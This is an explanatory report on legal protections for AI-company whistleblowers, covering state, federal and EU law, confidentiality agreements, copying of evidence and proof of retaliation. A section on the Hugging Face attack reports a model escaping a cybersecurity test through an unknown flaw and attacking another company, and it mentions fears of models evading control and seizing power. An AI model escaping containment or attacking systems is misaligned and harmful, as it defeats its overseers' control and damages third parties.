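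That expertise would address employees' lack of confidence in the government, which better drafting can't. AIWI, the group Koch founded, asked employees of frontier developers how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Every respondent chose "not very confident" or "not confident at all". People who answer an advocacy group's survey are unlikely to be typical, but a unanimous answer is still a bad sign for a law that relies on employees going to the government.

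In 2026, a safety researcher who fears that a model will help with a bioweapon has protection that was missing in 2025, and so does any employee who can point to a broken promise in a framework. "Illusion" seems too strong a word for their protection, but it fairly describes what contractors and outside evaluators got, and possibly what most engineers got.

No lawsuit or ruling under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026, though employees may have made confidential reports or settled disputes privately. SB 53 requires the attorney general to produce anonymised totals of covered employees' reports each year, starting in 2027. If the first total is close to zero, it will be hard to tell whether staff saw nothing worth reporting or did not trust the law.

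### New York's simpler rule

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which is not specific to AI, protects workers who warn about dangers that break no law. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's activity breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Until 2022 the worker needed both a violation and a danger, but now either is enough. The section now also covers former employees and individual contractors.

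The worker may tell a supervisor or a public body, including a member of Congress. She must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body unless, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. A tester in OpenAI's New York office has clearer protection than a colleague who does the same job in San Francisco, because she doesn't have to work out whether she is a covered employee or whether more than 50 people might die.

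New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, but Section 740 will protect workers who report violations. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state's general whistleblower statute has covered substantial and specific dangers too since 2025. California, where most of the relevant employees work, has the narrowest rule of the three states for warnings about dangers that break no law.

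### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would create a national rule similar to New York's. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to deal with the problem. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify, and it applies to AI companies of every size.

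It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Aschenbrenner's memo about weak protection for model weights would fit this description, but he would still have had to show that the directors who received it were suitable recipients.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back and twice the pay she had lost. No contract could remove these rights or force her into arbitration first.

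Congress took the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have had decades to interpret it. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads safe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that would arise only in speculative or improbable conditions did not qualify. Chambers got her job back the next year.

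This test is much easier for employees to meet than California's, but it could still exclude some of what AI researchers worry about most. A memo arguing that some future model might deceive everyone and seize power describes an enormous harm, but one with no date and a disputed probability. It is far less likely to qualify than a memo about a particular test planned for next week.

Another limit is that the bill, read strictly, covers a failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. If an employee told the government about a hazard before her managers had heard of it, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond. She would be safer if she told a manager first and kept a record of the answer.

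AIWI supports the bill but notes that it protects only employees and contractors. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes that the bill also cover reports that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. California's SB 53 already covers such reports when they concern a large developer's published framework, so it is broader than the federal bill in this respect.

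### Congress and the state laws

In June 2026 the bill was still in the committee that received it the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. So Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment among hundreds that senators filed for possible debate.

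The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate did not debate its own version, which failed to reach the floor on a 50–46 vote, according to POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. By 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a final text, possibly from the Senate committee's draft alone. There were still two versions in mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Unless the Senate returns to the bill, the AI protections can get in only if the negotiators add them.

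A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft in June 2026. It would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those "related to AI development".

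SB 53 is plainly such a law. If Congress suspended only SB 53's duty to publish and follow a safety framework, employees could no longer report a company's failure to follow its framework as a violation, even if every whistleblower section stayed in force. General statutes such as section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would probably survive, because they apply to every industry. New York's workers would lose much less protection than California's, since section 740 directly protects warnings about danger. The wording of the draft's own protections would determine how much they made up for this loss. Sayidali and colleagues praise them only "to an extent", and call Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals.

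Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so a Californian could probably use whichever law served her better. None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt since December 2025 to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

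### Europe's AI Act and the AI Office's tool

The European Union relies mainly on making dangerous conduct illegal. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. Failing to deal with a known danger can therefore be a breach that people can report under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to the act since August. Employees don't need to estimate how many people the danger could kill. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules.

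The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets insiders report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees might use it if no American agency has comparable expertise. They can, but European law would not stop a San Francisco company from firing them for it. Section 1107.1 does not include foreign regulators in its list of recipients, and a foreign regulator probably isn't a "government agency" under section 1102.5 either, so an American who used the tool would have to rely on anonymity for protection.

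### A warning before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face began when a model got out of a cybersecurity test through a previously unknown flaw. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had seen the danger beforehand and told the government, it would have been unclear whether these laws protected her.

Suppose she works for OpenAI in San Francisco, testing models' hacking skills. In June she writes a memo predicting that agents in next month's test could break out and attack another company. Her manager thanks her but changes nothing, so she sends the memo to the California attorney general. The table shows how each law would apply if OpenAI then fired her for sending it.

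| Law | In force in June 2026? | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Only if she could point to a violation, such as a broken promise in OpenAI's framework |
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | Yes | Only if she reasonably foresaw harm above the threshold |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, if she worked in New York | Probably, if she could explain the danger to health or safety |
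| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No, still a bill | Probably |
| EU directive, through the AI Act | No, not until August | Uncertain even after August, and only if she worked in the EU |

Her job probably makes her a covered employee under SB 53, and she is predicting two kinds of danger the law seems to cover, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model evading its developer's control. But even if she had predicted exactly what happened, the danger in her memo would probably have been too small for section 1107.1 to cover. The attack on Hugging Face apparently killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

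To gain protection, she would have to describe something worse. She could reasonably point to NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage by the White House's estimate. Agents that can break into one company might release something similar. If she estimates a 10% chance of a breakout, and a 1% chance that a breakout would cause more than $1 billion in damage, the combined chance is one in a thousand. It is unclear whether that is a "material" risk under SB 53, or whether lost data and days of interrupted business count as damage to "property". The law gives her a reason to stress the least likely outcome, which could make a sensible official take her less seriously.

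New York's law would not require her to make that calculation, but the danger must still be to health or safety. An attack on a software company mostly threatens data and money, so she would need to explain how people might get hurt, for example if the agents reached a hospital's network. Grassley's bill would fit better because it also covers dangers to national security and failures to respond to a danger, and her manager's inaction looks like such a failure. A named test with a date is also much more specific than a general fear of runaway AI.

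In Europe, she would have faced an exemption in the AI Act, which does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. If the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that the act did not cover the test, so there was no breach to report. National law might have helped her more. In Ireland, for example, the danger a worker reports need not be illegal.

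None of these laws would clearly protect her for warning Hugging Face. She did not know in June which company the agents would attack, but an employee who did know might first think of calling the likely victim, who could close the security hole faster than any regulator. Potential victims are not on the list of recipients in California, New York or Grassley's bill, and OpenAI could treat the call as a leak. Legislators could protect a short warning to a company in danger, as long as it left out the developer's secrets.

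After the attack, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing AI systems to another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. In August the bill was still waiting for a committee to consider amendments (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If Congress required companies to isolate such tests properly, a tester who saw a badly isolated one could report a violation of federal law. Section 1102.5 would then protect her without her having to estimate how much damage the agents might do.

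## Confidentiality agreements and documents taken as evidence

An employee whose warning the law protects may still have signed a contract that forbids her to criticise the company or keep any of its files. American law treats speaking out differently from taking documents to prove a claim. A contract can seldom stop her from reporting a crime to the authorities, but she may still be fired or sued for copying the evidence.

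The contracts contain two different promises. A confidentiality or non-disclosure agreement restricts sharing information, such as an unpublished test result. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism of the company, even when it concerns public information. It would stop an employee from calling the company's published safety report misleading, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow.

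### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them from ever criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed, according to Kelsey Piper, who saw it while reporting for Vox. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, could lose all their vested equity, according to a passage from her article quoted by Willison. Vested equity is the share of a company that an employee has already earned by working there long enough, and people normally keep it when they leave. Many companies offer extra severance pay in return for silence, but OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. An employment lawyer called this "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

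Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who refused to sign, wrote in an online discussion started by simeon_c that the equity he thought he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth nearly $2 million, as later reported, the family would have had roughly $350,000 left. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from revealing the company's secrets. He said he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say.

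Others in the discussion disagreed about how much ordinary confidentiality agreements matter. One thought they were reasonable and standard, and that secret non-disparagement agreements were far worse because people may take a signer's silence as a good sign. Another replied that people who are unsure what an agreement covers tend to share almost nothing. Both points seem right. If a former employee tells a legislator that OpenAI is careful, the legislator needs to know whether the employee has given up the right to say otherwise, but OpenAI's agreement forbade signers from disclosing this.

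Vox published Piper's article on 17 May. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, which Altman had signed and which gave the company wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign a lot of papers they haven't read closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in support of one side in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

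On 23 May, six days after the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It released former employees from their existing nondisparagement promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people are more likely to have the bargaining power to get one, so the exception may have covered some of those who knew most.

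### The "Right to Warn" letter

Eleven of the 13 people who signed the open letter of 4 June worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there all signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked companies to accept four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
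- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let employees raise concerns about risks with those bodies and the public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious because it concerns information as well as opinions. Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Trade secrets would help another organisation copy a system. The other confidential information is a much larger category, and includes internal discussions and details of safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. Under his definitions, an employee whose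 board and regulator had both ignored a bad test result could publish the result but not the method used to train the model.

The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if their company has one, but wanted them to remain free to go to the public until it does. This gives companies a good reason to create such a process. It leaves open who decides whether the process is adequate, and a company would probably judge its own adequate well before its staff did.

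### The complaint to the SEC and Rule 21F-17

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and followed up with a letter to its chair dated 1 July 2024. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up the rewards the SEC pays whistleblowers. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had changed the agreements and how many employees had asked permission to talk to federal authorities.

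The whistleblowers' lawyers, as summarised by Whistleblower Network News, say the complaint relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17. The rule, in force since 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such a person, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The SEC has treated restrictive wording as a violation even if the company never used it against anyone.

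The SEC imposed the first penalty in 2015, on the engineering company KBR, which had told witnesses in internal investigations that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without its legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody whom the wording had silenced. In 2023 Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements required departing employees to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. Monolith was privately held, so OpenAI was not exempt from the rule merely because its shares were not publicly traded.

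In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million, the largest penalty under the rule, over settlements with clients rather than employees. The clients had complained about their accounts, and the agreements let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI by early December 2026.

Even a successful complaint would have done little for Kokotajlo. A company can usually comply with the rule by adding a sentence that allows reports to the SEC, while keeping a lifelong ban on talking to newspapers. California law goes somewhat further. It forbids any employer policy that stops employees from reporting violations to a government agency. But whether a former employee can tell the public that a company is reckless still depends mostly on what she agreed to when she joined or left.

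### Terms at other developers

Companies rarely publish these contracts, so most of what outsiders know comes from disputes over them. Anthropic had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. In July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was removing the clauses and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

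In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind's British staff discovered that their employment contracts contained a lifelong ban on criticism. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using AI to save electricity, had resigned in October. She objected to the company's military work and to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud-computing deal with Israel, according to Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026). She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban, and colleagues then checked their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which cites the Washington Post.

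A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the restriction to former employees. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Google has also removed it from new contracts but left existing contracts unchanged. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one employee who thought the clause was there "to basically intimidate people" even if no court would enforce it.

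British law voids any part of a contract that prevents a protected disclosure, so the clause could not stop a DeepMind tester from reporting a danger to a regulator. The clause might still apply to someone like Liguori, because criticism of a lawful government contract is not necessarily a protected disclosure. She did not need secret documents to make that criticism.

Equity can also discourage criticism without any such clause, because shareholders lose money if a warning lowers the company's value. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked equity that he had already earned.

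### The immunity for disclosing trade secrets

An employee who hands over a company's files has some protection under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act made her immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it from the public. If she sues over retaliation, she may give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case on similar conditions.

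Unlike many whistleblower laws, the immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer can still sue an employee it failed to notify, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal act.

The immunity covers only reports of a "violation" of law, so an AI company employee who reports a danger that breaks no law has no immunity for any trade secrets she includes. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or European regulators. The word "solely" could exclude someone with mixed motives, such as an engineer who reports a false safety claim and keeps the same file to show her next employer.

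The immunity also applies only to liability under trade secret law. A company can still argue that the employee broke her contract, and the section expressly does not excuse other unlawful acts, such as accessing files "by unauthorized means". The section protects the disclosure but does not address any copying the employee did beforehand.

Two cases show that the immunity can depend on what an employee does with the documents. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken boxes of documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but the federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit at the start because nobody had yet shown what the documents contained or whether he meant to use them only to report a violation. The first employee to succeed, in 2018, was a dismissed manager who, according to Winston & Strawn, had given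 documents to her lawyer under a court order in her discrimination case. Her position was unusually strong, since most employees must decide what to copy before any court is involved.

### How courts judge employees who copy files

When trade secret immunity doesn't decide the case, courts usually weigh the employee's need for the documents against the employer's interest in keeping them. The best-known test comes from *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright*, which New Jersey's supreme court decided in 2010. Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, believed her company had denied her a promotion because she was a woman. She copied more than 1,800 pages of its files, many confidential, and gave them to her lawyers. The company fired her when it found out.

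The court listed seven considerations: how the employee got the document, what she did with it, what it contained, whether she broke a clear company policy, how its relevance compared with the disruption to the business, why she copied it instead of describing it to her lawyer, and how the result would affect the purposes of discrimination law and the rights of both sides. It restored a large jury award to Quinlan because the company could lawfully have dismissed her for taking the files, but not for her lawyer's use of one of them, a performance review of the man who got the promotion, to question a witness. An employer that dismisses someone after a document has been both taken and used in this way therefore risks a jury deciding that the lawyer's use of it was the real reason.

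In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), a federal appeals court in Ohio used a similar list but asked directly whether the employee could have preserved the evidence without breaking the employer's privacy policy. Kathy Niswander had joined an equal-pay lawsuit against her employer, and her lawyers asked her for relevant documents. She had none about pay, so she sent them customers' insurance files that she thought would help her remember how the company had retaliated against her. She had obtained the files honestly and gave them only to her lawyers. She still lost, because the files had little to do with equal pay and contained customers' private information, and she could have preserved her memories another way.

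A federal court in California was more favourable to the employee in *Erhart v. BofI* (2017). Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the online bank BofI, copied files that he believed showed wrongdoing and reported the bank to federal regulators. He also gave some of the files to people close to him for safekeeping. BofI sued him for breaking his confidentiality agreement, among other things. The judge refused to rule out his defence that enforcing the agreement would discourage whistleblowing. She thought the defence depended on whether he had acted reasonably, including whether he had good reason to fear that the bank would destroy evidence. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022.

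An employee can lose this defence by taking too many files. Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of data from a General Dynamics subsidiary before accusing it of defrauding the government. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled against her in 2011 because of her "vast and indiscriminate appropriation" of files. It suggested that an employee would have to explain why she reasonably needed the documents she took.

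These decisions give an AI engineer in San Francisco only rough guidance. *Quinlan* interprets New Jersey law, and *Niswander* concerns federal discrimination law. Erhart's and Cafasso's cases are more relevant, because the first arose in California and the second went to the appeals court that covers the state. But both mainly concern whether a company can sue for breach of contract, not whether it can dismiss someone. Even an employee who was justified in taking a document under employment law may still be prosecuted. In 2015 New Jersey's supreme court allowed prosecutors to charge a school-board clerk over files she had taken for her own employment lawsuit, though it said she could raise her reasons as a defence.

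### Two reports and 4,000 files

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco states in its published safety report that a new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. Two internal test reports show that the model did. Ruth, an engineer who helped write them, copies both to a USB drive and gives them only to the state attorney general.

Her colleague Martin has the same worry. He runs a program that copies 4,000 files from every project folder he can open to his personal cloud account. Besides the two reports, the files include training code, customer contracts and colleagues' performance reviews. He sends the two reports to the attorney general and keeps the rest in case they prove useful. The table applies the considerations from *Quinlan* and *Niswander* to both employees.

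| Consideration | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| How they got the files | Through her own work, which helps her | Through real permissions, but from folders he had no need to search |
| Who received them | The attorney general only, which helps her | The attorney general received two, and 3,998 sit in a private account |
| What they contain | Confidential but directly relevant | Mostly irrelevant, with trade secrets and private information |
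| Why they copied them | To show that a public statement is false | The same for two files, and only a guess for the others |
| Company policy | She broke it | He broke it |
| Other ways to preserve the evidence | She could have given the titles and dates | He could have done that, or copied only two |
| Disruption to the company | Little | Considerable, since it must trace thousands of files and perhaps warn customers |
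| Purpose of the law | Favours her | Favours him for two files only |

Company policy counts against both of them, but it isn't decisive. Every AI company has a confidentiality policy, so if breaking it were always unjustified, no employee could ever justify taking evidence.

Ruth's main difficulty is that she might not have needed copies. If she had told the attorney general exactly which reports to ask for, the state could have demanded them. Her best answer would be a specific reason to think the reports would be altered or deleted first. If a manager had asked her to rewrite the results, or the company automatically deleted drafts after 30 days, a judge would probably understand why she copied them. Without such a reason, a careful note of the titles, dates and findings would have been safer for her, though less convincing to an official who had never heard of her.

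The trade secret immunity should cover Ruth's disclosure, because she gave the reports to a state official in confidence and suspected a violation of the law against false safety statements. It should also cover Martin's disclosure of the same two reports. It would not cover the other 3,998 files, which he has not disclosed to any official or lawyer. A court could well find that he was an honest whistleblower and still make him return the files and pay damages.

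The company's data-loss prevention software may raise the same first alert for both, showing an engineer on the testing team moving a document labelled "confidential" to a place the company doesn't control. Many systems raise an alert at the first match, before the transfer finishes, and if Martin packed everything into one encrypted archive, the log might show a single file. The size of the transfer could also mislead an analyst, because two reports with recordings of the tests could come to 300 megabytes, while 4,000 text files averaging 50 kilobytes would take up only 200 megabytes.

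Access logs would usually show the difference fairly soon, since Ruth opened two files and Martin opened 4,000. But if Martin spread the downloads over 40 working days, that would be 100 a day, which may be normal for an engineer who searches code. Opening only a few files doesn't prove innocence either, because a spy who knows what to look for may need only two.

The analyst would learn more by reading the files than by counting them. Training code and customer contracts suggest theft, or at least carelessness, while two reports that contradict a public safety statement suggest that someone is collecting evidence. An analyst who concludes from Ruth's files that she is collecting evidence has probably identified a whistleblower.

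## Proving that a dismissal for leaking was retaliation

If the company dismisses Ruth, it will probably say that she broke its security rules by copying two confidential reports. She will say that it dismissed her for sending them to the attorney general. Both could be true, because her managers may have been angry about both the copying and the disclosure. The result of her lawsuit would then depend heavily on what each side has to prove.

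### The contributing-factor test

Until 2022, many California courts looked for a single true reason for a dismissal, using a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 job-discrimination case. The employee shows facts that suggest retaliation, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. The test works well enough when the employer's reason is either genuine or invented, but Ruth would struggle to prove pretext because she really did break the rule.

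In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), California's supreme court rejected that test for claims under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in home-improvement stores. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint to shades nobody had ordered, so that the store would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the practice but let the supervisor keep evaluating Lawson, who often missed his sales targets. Some months later, PPG fired him, citing poor evaluations and a lack of progress under a performance plan. A federal judge rejected Lawson's claim because he had too little evidence that this reason was a pretext.

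Kruger held that section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which the legislature added in 2003 after the Enron scandal, sets a different test. The employee must prove that the protected report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. It need not be the main factor, and the employer's other reasons can be genuine. If she proves this, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, repeats the test almost word for word.

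Section 806 of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets the same test for employees of listed companies. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant reports that had to be independent. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find "retaliatory intent". In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court, as Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) explains. An employee has to show that the company treated her worse because of her report, but not that anyone bore her ill will. The company can still be liable if a manager likes a whistleblower and dismisses her only to calm the team down.

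The Supreme Court also said that the employer's defence depends on whether the company would have done the same to an "otherwise identical employee" who had made no protected report. For Ruth, that would be a colleague who copied the same two reports to the same kind of USB drive and told no official. About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use this standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024).

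Murray then lost his verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of three judges found this too broad, because a report must help to cause the dismissal. For example, if a company asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before it fires a whistleblower, her report has affected the process but has not necessarily helped to cause the dismissal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. The Second Circuit covers New York, but the appeals court that covers California has used the broader wording, which Kruger also quoted, so a close case could be decided differently in San Francisco than in New York.

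### The stricter but-for test

Under a but-for test, the employee must prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. The Supreme Court applied this test in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) to claims that an employer punished someone for complaining about discrimination.

Suppose jurors think it 80% likely that Ruth's report played some part in her dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She loses under the but-for test, because there is only a 40% chance that the report made the difference. But she wins under the contributing-factor test, because 80% is enough to show that the report played a part, while 60% is too low for the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That standard has no official number but means something like "highly probable".

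New York's section 740 covers more kinds of danger than California's law, but it has no contributing-factor clause, so a tester who relies on it may well find it harder to prove why the company fired her.

Employers have won under the California test. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, describes a Sacramento County employee who lost before trial because undisputed evidence showed that the county would have dismissed her anyway. In *Han v. Pfizer*, which National Law Review summarises, a judge agreed that a compliance employee's reports could be protected even though finding the risks he reported was his job, but Pfizer still won before trial. It had dismissed him over his performance, and he had repeated some of his concerns while challenging a notice that he was underperforming.

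### Evidence of pretext

Ruth does not have to prove pretext under section 1102.6, but proving it would help her a great deal, since a company with a good reason to fire her has little need to invent another. Most of the evidence is in the company's files. She can demand it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents.

Timing is weaker evidence in a leak case than in most others. A whistleblower usually copies documents shortly before she reports, so a quick dismissal could be a response to either the copying or the report. Evidence of what the managers knew on each date is more useful. If they decided to dismiss her on Monday and first heard on Wednesday that she had gone to the attorney general, her report cannot have contributed to the decision, unless they already suspected that she might make one.

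Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), a court presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected conduct, including reports under section 1102.5. Farella Braun + Martel's *Navigating California's New Rebuttable Presumption Law* explains that the employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason, and the employee must then show that the reason is a pretext. A company with a log of Ruth copying files can easily give a reason, so she would probably do better to rely on section 1102.6. The presumption also may not cover warnings about dangers that break no law, because SB 53's whistleblower sections are in a new chapter of the Labor Code, as Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* shows, and the 2023 law does not name that chapter.

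How the company treated other people who broke the same rule is often better evidence. If 25 engineers copied confidential files to USB drives last year, and the company dismissed Ruth but only sent the other 24 a reminder, it will struggle to prove that it would have dismissed a colleague who did the same thing but had not blown the whistle. It would have to show that Ruth's conduct was worse, for example because she took more sensitive files or lied to the investigator. Monitoring helps Ruth here, because the company's logs also recorded the other engineers' breaches.

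A written reason from the day of the dismissal is useful to both sides because neither can easily revise it later. At-will employers usually do not have to write one, so its absence proves little by itself, but without one the company can choose its explanation after hearing the employee's case. Courts are suspicious when an explanation changes, for example from "you copied files" to "your work was poor", though adding detail to the same reason does not count as a change.

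It also matters who ordered the search of Ruth's files and why. An automatic alert sent to an analyst who has never heard of her suggests ordinary enforcement, but a request from the manager whose safety report she contradicted suggests retaliation, even if a different executive signed the dismissal. Murray's jurors asked the judge whether "UBS" meant only the person who made the final decision or also the people who had influenced it. The judge told them to consider whether anyone who knew of Murray's complaint had affected the decision because of that complaint.

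### Searches that find a breach by almost anyone

An employer with detailed logs can usually find a real breach if it searches far enough back. Suppose an ordinary employee sends, opens or copies 40 items a day and breaks some confidentiality rule once in every 2,000 actions, perhaps by forwarding a document to the wrong list. A search of one week's records would have about a 10% chance of finding a breach. A search of a year's records, covering about 10,000 actions, would have a more than 99% chance.

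An employee who did commit the breach can still argue that the company would not have looked for it if she had not blown the whistle. The company would then have to show that it would have found the breach anyway and dismissed her for it. If it normally discovers 30% of such breaches and dismisses half of the employees it catches, the chance that it would have dismissed her anyway is only 15%.

Courts do not always accept that a report caused a dismissal because it led the employer to discover misconduct. Michael Koziara, a railway foreman, reported a leg injury, and while investigating it, his employer learned that he had taken some of its wooden ties without permission. It dismissed him for theft. A jury found for Koziara under a railway-safety law with the same burdens of proof, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict in *Koziara v. BNSF* (2016). The court accepted that his report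 had led to the discovery but did not think this made it a legal cause of the dismissal. An AI company that read a year of an employee's messages because she wrote to a regulator would find this defense much harder to make, since a railway has ordinary reasons to investigate an injury.

There are good reasons to let companies discipline whistleblowers who break their rules. If a report gave its author immunity, an engineer who expected to lose his job for copying model weights could protect himself by sending the attorney general a complaint. A security team also cannot read everyone's logs, so it has to start with the people who set off alerts. And a company that used to ignore small breaches may decide after a theft that it has to act on them. It should tell staff about the stricter policy before dismissing anyone under it, because otherwise the first person it punishes can fairly ask why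 the change began with her.

### Whether opening an investigation is retaliation

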